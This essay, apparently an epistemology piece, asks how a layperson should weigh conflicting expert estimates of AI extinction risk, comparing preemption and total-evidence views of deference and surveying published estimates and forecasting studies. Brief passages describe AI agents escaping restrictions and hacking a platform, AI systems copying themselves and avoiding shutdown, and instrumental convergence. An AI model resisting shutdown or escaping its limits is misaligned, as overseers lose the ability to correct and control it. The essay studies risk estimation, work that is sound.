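# What a layperson should believe when AI experts disagree about extinction risk

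## A layperson facing experts who disagree

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about extinction risk, the probability that AI causes human extinction. This disagreement is a problem for laypeople, who lack the training to assess the question by the field's own methods and so have to rely largely on others for an answer. The problem belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people rely on one another for knowledge.

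Suppose a layperson guesses that AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction, then asks four AI researchers with equally good credentials for their estimates. They answer 0.1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Real researchers differ as widely. What should the layperson now believe?

### Credences and odds

Each of the five numbers is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence of 0 means certainty that an event will not happen, and a credence of 1 means certainty that it will. A credence of 0.2, or 20%, is how confident you would be of drawing the red ball from a bag of one red ball and four white ones. Two people can have different credences in the same event without either having made an arithmetic mistake, because they have different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently.

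These probabilities can also be written as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 20% gives odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. The researchers' answers become 1 to 999, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 7 to 3, and the layperson's guess becomes 1 to 49.

Odds are useful here because percentages make differences near zero look smaller than they are. Less than five percentage points separate 0.1% from 5%, while sixty-five separate 5% from 70%, so a researcher who says 5% seems much closer to one who says 0.1%. But going from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 53, and going from 5% to 70% multiplies them by about 44, so in odds the researcher at 5% is slightly closer to the one at 70%. The distance between two experts therefore depends partly on the scale, which matters to anyone looking for a point between them.

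### Authority and credentials

The layperson's dependence on the four researchers is ordinary. Almost everyone who knows the age of the earth, the contents of a pill or the date of their own birth knows it because somebody told them. C. S. Lewis wrote that people hold ninety-nine per cent of their beliefs on authority, a line that Jäger (2022) quotes at the start of *Epistemic Authority*. Sometimes people could check a claim but have other things to do. Often, as Jäger points out, they lack the intellectual resources to settle the question. An opinion on extinction risk draws on how engineers train AI systems, how fast the systems improve and how well anyone can control them, and few laypeople could check even one of these. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that for a layperson facing an expert, rationality sometimes consists in "refusing to think for oneself", as quoted in *Experts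 and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018).

An epistemic authority on a question is a person or group who is much better placed than you to find the truth about it, and whom you have reason to see that way. A slight advantage is not enough. Jäger observes that we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority is also relative to the person and the question. A grandmother who knows little about fish can still be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe, and a virologist who is an authority on a pandemic may not be one on plumbing. Finally, a brilliant forecaster cannot guide you if you know nothing about them, because you have no reason to think they are well placed. You may also trust a charlatan who misleads you.

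Credentials such as a doctorate, a chair or a post at a leading laboratory show that other people have recognised someone as an expert. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip distinguishes two conceptions of expertise. On the status conception, an expert is anyone publicly recognised as one. On the reliability conception, an expert must have a record of being right. Both pose a problem for the advice to defer to experts. People with status are easy to identify, but they can be biased or misinformed. Reliable people deserve deference, but a layperson can check their record only by finding out the truth independently, and anyone who can do that hardly needs the expert. As a compromise, Worsnip tentatively suggests treating people with the status of experts as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable.

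By that standard all four researchers qualify. But if the available evidence supports a particular credence in extinction, 0.1% and 70% cannot both be near it, so at least one of the four is not well placed to answer this question despite having the credentials, and the example doesn't show which one. Philosophers disagree about whether the public has any part in settling such questions. According to Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, nobody has expert authority unless the non-expert public judges them to be an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the public is not equipped to decide between experts who disagree.

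### One doctor, then two

Suppose, though, that you have found an authority. What should you do with the authority's opinion? There are two main theories.

Preemption is the view that an authority's belief replaces your own reasons on a question rather than being added to them. Its best-known defender is Linda Zagzebski, who modelled it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Zagzebski (2014) holds in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that taking someone as an epistemic authority means letting their belief replace your reasons in this way. You still remember those reasons, but they no longer count toward what you believe, much as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not also weigh being in a hurry against the risk of a fine.

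The total-evidence view is that you should weigh an authority's belief, which may be very strong evidence, together with all your other evidence. Lackey, who defends a version of this view, thinks of experts as advisers. You may give an adviser's word enormous weight, but you still use your own reasons as well.

A medical case shows the difference. You find a lump, have a hunch that it is malignant, and put the chance at 30%. A doctor examines it, says that it is benign, and puts the chance of malignancy at 3%. On preemption, you now believe that the lump is benign, put the chance of malignancy at 3%, and give your hunch no weight. On the total-evidence view, you also think that the lump is very probably benign, but your hunch still counts for a little, so you might settle at 4% or 5%. The two views differ only slightly when the doctor is good and the hunch is poor, but they still differ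 when you and the doctor agree. If you had already suspected, for a decent reason, that the lump was harmless, the total-evidence view would allow you to be a little surer than the doctor's word alone could make you, while on preemption your own reason would add nothing.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* limits preemption to domain-specific reasons, those that bear on the question itself, such as the feel of the lump or anything you have read about cysts. In the AI case, an argument about how AI systems behave would be one. You can still use domain-independent reasons, which a layperson can assess without the expertise, such as an expert's track record, interests or standing among colleagues. Grundmann also includes plain contradictions in what the expert says and conflicts with what other disciplines have established. Evidence that you have reason to think the expert never considered is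 exempt too. If the lump has doubled in size since the examination, you can still take that into account.

A defeater is a consideration that takes away the support a reason gave to a belief. Suppose you believe a lump is benign because your doctor said so. A biopsy that finds cancer rebuts your belief by giving you a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion. If you learn instead that the doctor was looking at another patient's scan, you have no new reason to think the lump is malignant, but the doctor's verdict no longer supports your belief. This is an undercutting defeater. On Grundmann's account, an expert's opinion undercuts a layperson's own domain-specific reasons because it shows that the layperson's reading of them should not be relied on. Adding more reasons of the same kind therefore cannot restore the lost support. Similarly, someone who learns that a red lamp is lighting an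 object gains no further reason to believe the object is red by looking again and seeing that it still appears red.

Now a second doctor, as well qualified as the first, examines the lump and says that it is malignant.

Preemption has difficulty with this case. Either doctor's verdict alone would have replaced your own reasons, but you cannot adopt both. You might have chosen between them by how the lump feels or what you have read about cysts, but preemption rules out using those reasons. Lackey argues that a non-expert has no obvious independent way to pick the more reliable of two radically opposed experts, and that experts who disagree over one question usually disagree over many others that bear on it. Reasons that don't depend on medical knowledge would help if you had any, such as one doctor specialising in such lumps or a third doctor agreeing with one of them. If the two doctors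 are equal in these respects too, you have no basis left for choosing between them.

The total-evidence view has a different difficulty. It lets you keep weighing the experts' verdicts alongside your own hunch, but two equally strong verdicts on opposite sides cancel, leaving only the hunch. So you are back at 30%, as though you had never seen a doctor. An opinion that counted for almost nothing against one expert now decides between two, just when you have learned that the question is hard even for people trained to answer it. A defender can say that the disagreement is itself evidence and should lower your trust in the hunch as well. That seems right, but your conclusion then depends on how much weight each piece of evidence should get, which the total-evidence view does not specify.

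### Believing something and giving it a probability

The medical case used both a verdict ("benign") and a number (3%) without distinguishing them. This did little harm with one doctor, but the two need to be separated for extinction risk. To believe a proposition outright, such as "AI will cause extinction", is to take it to be true. One can also disbelieve it or suspend judgment. To adopt a probability is to pick a point on a continuous scale. Jäger notes that Zagzebski discusses authority in terms of outright belief, and most of the debate over preemption has done the same, but the four researchers have offered the layperson probabilities.

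Translating the four researchers' answers into yes-or-no beliefs would lose nearly everything of interest. Those at 0.1%, 5% and 20% do not believe that AI will cause extinction. The one at 70% thinks it more likely than not, but might well decline to say flatly that it will. Possibly none of the four believes it will, in which case they do not disagree in their beliefs, although one thinks extinction hundreds of times more probable than another does. Jäger remarks that any difference in credence strictly counts as disagreement. By that standard, the layperson at 2% disagrees with all four, including the two nearest.

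The change also affects what it means to defer. When preemption is applied to credences, you adopt the authority's number and let the fact that the authority holds it replace your own reasons. Jäger reports that even adopting the number is contentious. Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a credence in light of new evidence, and someone who applies it to an expert's announcement will not generally arrive at the expert's number. The result depends on what they thought beforehand and how much they trust the expert.

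Being right also becomes harder to define. One of Zagzebski's tests for an authority is whether you judge that you are more likely to form a true belief by adopting the authority's belief than by working the matter out yourself. An outright belief is true or false, but a credence of 20% does not become false if humanity survives. We can instead measure how close the credence was to the outcome. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the credence and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. If there is no extinction, the researcher at 70% scores 0.49 and the one at 5% scores 0.0025; if there is, they score 0.09 and about 0.90. Such scores separate good forecasters from bad ones over hundreds of weather forecasts. They cannot do so for a single event, because nobody would be left to calculate them after an extinction, and even if humanity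 survives, a poorly reasoned credence may happen to be closer to the outcome than a well-reasoned one.

When experts disagree about a probability rather than a diagnosis, the layperson gains the option of an intermediate view. Someone who hears estimates of 5% and 20% can adopt any figure in between, whereas a patient who cannot choose between "benign" and "malignant" has no third diagnosis to adopt and can only withhold belief.

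### Four procedures

The layperson in the example can proceed in four ways:

- Choose one researcher to believe, and so end at 0.1%, 5%, 20% or 70%.
- Combine the estimates into one by a fixed rule, which is known as pooling; a plain average of the four gives about 24%.
- Suspend judgment, which means deliberately taking no view on the question, as distinct from never having considered it.
- Reason for oneself, and so return to 2% or to some better-considered figure of one's own.

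Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compared many of these options: adopting the belief of most experts, giving up on the question, assessing the evidence for oneself, and weighing the experts' impressions together with one's own. He argued that thinking controversial issues through for oneself is unwise in much the way that diagnosing one's own abdominal pains is, and that a layperson should follow the experts where they agree and suspend judgment where they do not. Recent work, including Moldovan (2025), in *The limits of autonomous critical thinking*, has re-examined the case of people who reason for themselves. Huemer's examples, however, were issues like gun control and creationism, on which people take sides. A layperson who has four probabilities may reasonably ask why the only choices should be taking a side and having no view.

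Each of the two theories of deference is compatible with more than one of the four procedures. Preemption seems to suit choosing one expert, but a group can also be an authority, and a layperson who treats the four researchers as a single authority might replace their own estimate with the researchers' average. The total-evidence view fits naturally with combining the estimates, including the layperson's 2% as a fifth estimate with much less weight. It also allows choosing one researcher if the evidence favours that researcher strongly enough.

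Preemption remains in dispute. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, defends it at book length against the ten most common challenges, while Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties towards experts would remain if we gave it up. Philosophers have developed this literature mostly without considering AI, and their usual examples of authorities are physicians, pastors, physicists and weather forecasters. Grundmann's earlier article mentions AI scientists, but only as people who misuse the word "knowledge" by saying that knowledge "has turned out false", a mistake any layperson may correct. Applying these theories to probabilities of extinction is therefore partly new work, and the following sections note where they go beyond what the philosophers have argued.

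## How far apart the estimates are and what they measure

Real researchers' estimates are harder to compare than the four in the example, because they often refer to different events, dates or conditions. Part of the spread would disappear if the researchers all answered the same question. A layperson needs to know how large that part is, since only the rest is disagreement about extinction risk.

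### Statements by individual researchers

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This estimate is relatively clear because it names an event and a period and has no conditions attached.

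A few weeks later, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Irving does not present the figure as precise, but uses it to show that several of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. Axios (2026) similarly writes in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that the 10% figures common inside AI companies can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Readers who think such numbers are too imprecise to use have a reason to consider suspending judgment. But the numbers still express degrees of belief, and Irving's is at least five times the minimum that Hubinger gave.

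Other warnings include no probability. According to a September 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, the OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams warned that humans could face extinction within three years. "Could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero, so a layperson learns that Williams is worried, but very little about how likely Williams thinks extinction is.

Paul Christiano has given several estimates that are easy to confuse. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, according to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you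 will die*. The most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below one half, and an accident could kill most of an audience without killing everyone on earth.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes two numbers that Christiano gave in the same lecture. Christiano expected "something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover if developers took the fastest and easiest route. Christiano also saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would have ended normal life for the listener, who might be dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage. Wilkins opens the article by combining the two into a coin toss over the next year or so, which drops the condition on the first number and adds a time limit that Christiano gave only for the second. Neither number is an estimate of extinction risk, and the 20% includes outcomes other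 than death.

Yann LeCun is at the other end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" referred in the interview to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restrictions, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. LeCun blamed the incidents on poor design and oversight and called them "totally preventable".

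Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, is also sceptical, on narrower grounds. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He accepts that AI is already doing harm and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will presumably arrive eventually. He objects that even if AI had a motive and superior intelligence, someone would still have to explain how these lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen anyone do so convincingly.

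LeCun and Marcus attached no probability to these denials. "Not worried at all" might mean zero, 0.1%, or even 1% for someone who is hard to alarm. Axios reports that Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him calling 10% "a not unreasonable estimate". Worried researchers seem more willing than sceptics to give numbers, so a layperson who simply collects published figures will probably end up with a set skewed towards high estimates.

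### Surveys and panels

Asking a whole group the same question avoids some of these difficulties. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for a record of accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing, within five years, more than a tenth of everyone then alive. Panellists answered for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, progress by 2030 is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

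The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 for the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years for the rapid one.

A median is the middle answer, with half of the group below it and half above. A median of 10% could come from a panel that nearly agrees or from one split between estimates near zero and estimates above 50%. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel both thought rapid progress more dangerous, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

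People who work on extinction risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more, so some people in the field do give estimates comparable to the highest one in the four-expert example, although the survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

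The best-known survey of the wider field dates from autumn 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In one version of the question, AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. AI has changed a great deal in the three years since, so these figures are better read as a record of opinion in 2023 than as a report of current opinion.

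A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) all came up more often. Another 4% were about alignment and control, which many researchers closely connect with extinction risk.

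The answers support Karanam's conclusion that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios, but they do not show that researchers think extinction is improbable. Someone who puts extinction risk at 5% may well worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening. The 3.4% is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10%, which is a probability.

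The same caution applies to a survey that Sandle (2026) described in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 2% might favour that because they think 2% is far too high when everyone's life is at stake. Another who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful developer would take the lead.

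### How much depends on the question

Setting the estimates side by side shows how few of them concern the same thing.

| Who | Figure | Event | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | none |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of AI | no date given | none |
| Christiano | about 50% | AI takeover | no date given | fastest route taken |
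| Christiano | about 20% | listener dead, enslaved or caught in collateral damage | within a year | none |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research | 2% | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | slow AI progress |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research | 10% | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | rapid AI progress |
| Median of 59 safety leaders | 25% | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | none |
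| Median AI author, 2023 | 5% | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | no date given | none |

Knowing which event an estimate covers matters most when the event's name is vague. People in the field speak of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but Axios notes that "doom" is a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that anybody dies. Deccan Chronicle's headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) could refer to anything from widespread disruption to extinction.

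Even when the questions are carefully defined, estimates vary widely with the size of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how likely AI is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert said 62%. For a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 5%, even with rapid AI progress.

An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction, so estimates of the two also differ. One AI safety researcher puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%, and largely accepts a colleague's guess that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two gives an extinction risk of roughly 9%. A journalist could accurately report this researcher's estimate as 35% for takeover or 9% for extinction.

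Several of the 59 safety leaders had trouble with the term "disempowerment". One put the risk of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The question also did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of indirect routes to disaster, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

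The date attached to an estimate is easy to change by accident. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave 2030 as the date for the 10% figure, but Hubinger had spoken of a decade, which runs to 2036. If the risk were spread evenly over those ten years, it would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. If the risk grew as the systems became more capable, that figure would be lower.

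The wording of a question can change the estimates even when the event stays almost the same. Fortune (2026) reports that in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median probability was 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, but 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different respondents answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the researchers surveyed still gave a median twice as high for the narrower event. Perhaps mentioning a particular way for things to go wrong made the outcome easier to imagine.

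The expert panel offers a rough measure of how much of the total spread such differences could explain, because the same people answered for several dates and both scenarios. Their median rises from 0.08% for 2030 under slow progress to 10% for 2100 under rapid progress, which multiplies the odds by about 139. In the four-expert example, the odds at the highest estimate are about 2,300 times those at the lowest. If the researcher at 0.1% had been thinking of 2030 and slow progress, and the one at 70% of 2100 and rapid progress, those two differences might account for most of the gap, leaving a factor of about 17 in the odds, roughly the distance between 5% and 47%. If the second researcher had also meant takeover when the first meant extinction, the remaining gap would be smaller still.

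That is close to a best case for explaining the disagreement away, and the real estimates don't all fit it. Hubinger and the panel both give 10%, but Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone within ten years, while the panel's is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. Extinction by 2036 would count as a catastrophe by 2100, so Hubinger's answer to the panel's question would have to be above 10%, and presumably well above it, especially since Hubinger's 10% also has to allow for slow progress. Their estimates would therefore be further apart if they answered the same question, so a layperson can't assume that clearing up definitions always brings experts closer together.

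### Who was asked

The surveys also differ in whom they include. The summit organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserve attention. Critics added that someone who thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely or very distant has little reason to become a leader in AI safety, and that researchers concerned with present-day AI harms often call themselves AI ethicists and rarely attend such events. One critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another objected that the results combined the field's leading thinkers with much less influential people, and suggested checking whether the strongest critics of the prevailing view had been invited.

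Another objection was that the organisers had given attendees essays by prominent members of the community to read before polling them. The organisers thought this had little effect, because attendees' own votes had soon decided which essays were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading any. This objection was mainly about the survey's questions on which problems deserve more money and effort, and has less bearing on the probabilities. The first objection, that an event on extinction risk attracts people of a certain outlook, does bear on the probabilities, and the organisers accepted it.

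Selection can also lower the estimates. A survey of everyone who publishes on AI covers people who chose to build the technology, and those most convinced that it will kill everyone have a reason to stay away or, like Coxon, to leave. Concern may also depend on rank within a company. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that its more senior staff are more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Whether researchers work in universities or industry may matter less than one would expect, since Karanam found that about the same small share of each group had existential risk as their main worry.

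Nobody knows how much of the gap between the 59 safety leaders and the expert panel comes from selection, because the two groups were asked about different events. Selection cannot easily explain the variation within each group. The summit's attendees had similar backgrounds and answered the same question in the same month, yet one said 5% and another 95%. Those who expected an earlier arrival of AI that could do almost all jobs tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

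### Disagreement about the same question

Estimates varied even more in a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After analysts excluded the seven people who answered exactly zero, 5% of the remaining forecasters gave probabilities below one in a million and another 5% gave probabilities above 37%. Those answers differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands, even though everyone was forecasting the same event by the same date.

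To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to locate the source of their disagreement. The results, published in 2024, include estimates from 22 participants of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The concerned group, all experts on AI or related risks, gave a median of 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, whose claim to authority is their record of prediction rather than knowledge of AI, gave a median of 0.12%. Expressed as odds, the concerned group's median was about 200 times the sceptics'.

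The participants discussed each other's arguments at length and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030, so that the two sides could agree on what to watch for. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants forecast the probability of such a finding and how much it would change their views.

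Neither side moved much towards the other during the study. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the strongest cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap of nearly twenty percentage points by only about one.

The organisers found more support for two explanations of the disagreement than for misunderstanding or different short-term expectations. Weeks of structured argument should have narrowed the gap more if the sides had simply misunderstood each other, and the cruxes should have explained more of it if they had mainly disagreed about the next few years. The first of the better-supported explanations was that the sides had different long-term expectations, including how quickly AI would transform the world and how well people would respond. The second was a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from how rarely anything so drastic happens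 and wanted strong evidence before departing from that. The concerned group thought creating something more capable than humans was dangerous enough that the burden of proof lay with anyone who called it safe.

The two groups gave similar answers to one question, which covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So the sceptics thought AI could do serious harm, but they rejected the claim that it has a substantial chance of ending or ruining civilisation this century.

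*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) illustrates such a difference in expectations. Klainerman, a mathematician and not an AI researcher, grants that AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics. But many extinction scenarios depend on AI systems that keep improving themselves without human help, and Klainerman sees present systems as improving only components of that process, under human direction. Others see the same results as the beginning of such self-improvement. Christiano, for one, fears that AI will enter a rapid cycle of it.

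Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in a study published in 2025 and found two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Despite this split, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The groups also differed in knowledge. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. Those least concerned about the risks were the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

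Field's result may mean that some experts are unworried because they have never encountered the main arguments. If so, their credentials in AI give them little authority on extinction risk. But they may instead have never learned the subject's vocabulary because they already found the subject implausible. Familiarity with an argument also doesn't prove that it is sound. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks hearing the case for concern from people who knew it well, and hardly changed their estimates.

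## Preemption when the authorities conflict

Some disagreement about extinction risk remains even among people who answer the same question and know each other's arguments. A layperson who wants to defer must defer to people who contradict one another. This is a particular problem for preemption, because its defenders developed it mainly for a layperson facing a single authority.

### The thesis and the track-record argument

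In Zagzebski's formulation, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for you to believe it, and this reason replaces all your other reasons for or against believing it.

Zagzebski's first test for an authority is whether you are more likely to reach the truth by adopting their belief than by working it out yourself. Her second is whether a belief you take from them is more likely to survive your own conscientious reflection than one you work out yourself. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) defines conscientiousness as using our faculties as well as we can to get the truth. Both tests compare the authority only with you, so all four researchers in the example could pass them at once.

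The main argument for the thesis comes from Raz and concerns track records. Your error rate falls to the expert's only where you follow the expert. Suppose an expert answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 60 correctly, and your mistakes are unrelated to the expert's. You will disagree on about 42 questions, and the expert will be right on 36 of them. If you always follow the expert, you score 90. If you overrule the expert in a third of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, you lose 12 right answers, gain 2, and score 80.

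Zagzebski also cites experiments, which Lackey describes, in which rats and people guess whether a light will flash green or red. If 75% of the flashes are green, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only 75% of the time, so they are right about 62% of the time.

Lackey replies that you could match the expert's score without discarding your own reasons, by giving the expert's word enough weight that it always outweighs them. You might even score higher by overruling the expert only when you are certain the expert is wrong. In the example with 100 questions, this policy raises your score above the expert's if you are right in more than half of the cases where you use it.

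In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann doubts that laypeople would be right that often. People judge their own competence partly by how easily an answer comes to them and how well it fits what they already believe, and psychological research by Dunning suggests these signs mislead people who know little about a subject. Grundmann accepts that this is an empirical question. He also denies that you can give the expert's word whatever weight it needs to override your own view, since the weight should reflect how much more trustworthy the expert is. Suppose an expert has 55% credence in a claim, you have 10%, and you consider the expert twice as trustworthy as yourself. The weighted average is 40%, so you end up thinking the claim is probably false although the expert thinks it is probably true.

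Grundmann's example shows that weighing and deferring give different answers, but it does not show that weighing gives the worse one. If two thermometers have unrelated errors, typically one degree for the better and two degrees for the worse, an average that counts the better one four times as heavily has a typical error of about 0.9 degrees. This average is more accurate than the better thermometer alone. Adding a poorer source to a good one can therefore help if the poorer one has information that the good one lacks. For probabilities, the track-record argument works only if a layperson's reasons add nothing to what the expert already knows.

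### Why an expert's opinion defeats your reasons

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann build that condition into their version of preemption. On their view, an authority's belief undercuts your own evaluation of the evidence because the authority has probably evaluated the same evidence better. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel restates the view for credences, so that learning that an authority's credence is 20% gives you a reason to adopt 20% in place of your own assessment.

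Grundmann explains preemption with an example from mental arithmetic. Someone asks for the sum of 175,998 and 22,453, and Bryan, who is extremely good at sums, answers 198,451 within seconds. If you worked it out yourself and got the same answer, your calculation would change nothing. If you got a different answer, you would probably have made a mistake, so you should still believe Bryan's.

The general argument has the same form. The authority's judgment is probably the rational response to the evidence, and the authority has probably considered all the relevant evidence you have. If you then weigh that evidence yourself, you either keep the authority's judgment, in which case weighing it was pointless, or depart from it, which is probably irrational.

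In the four-expert example, the layperson's 2% might be based on the idea that people can always switch a computer off. AI researchers know this argument. One may think it makes extinction very unlikely, and another may think it fails against a system that can prevent the shutdown. Each researcher's estimate already reflects their view of the argument, so a layperson who lowers a researcher's 20% because of it is counting it twice.

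Grundmann attaches three conditions to the argument. You must have no reason to think that you have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment depends on matters outside the field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer. All three conditions are open to doubt for extinction risk.

Jäger doubts that laypeople can generally assume that an expert has considered their reasons, and retells a story from when the philosopher Bocheński was training as a pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński planned to fly part of a long route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but the instructor had apparently never considered the reasons for the plan. Similarly, estimates of extinction risk depend partly on how governments would respond to early disasters,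 and knowing how to train an AI system does not make anyone an authority on governments. A retired civil servant may have evidence about government responses that no AI researcher has considered, and preemption would still let the civil servant use it.

The sceptics and the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration exchanged arguments for weeks and hardly changed their minds. Perhaps one side reasoned badly, or perhaps the evidence allows both views. If it allows both, a layperson who departs from an expert's number is not necessarily irrational, but they would still need some reason to think that the evidence allows their own number.

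### Outrageous claims and dissenting colleagues

Someone who guessed 2% may find a researcher's estimate of 70% absurd. Zagzebski allows an outrageous belief to count against the person who holds it. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann objects that this relies on reasons that preemption excludes. If your own medical beliefs carry no weight once the doctor has spoken, you cannot use them to dismiss the doctor.

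A feeling of absurdity is not a good guide to what is false either. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice because the two remaining doors seem equally likely to hide the car, but switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

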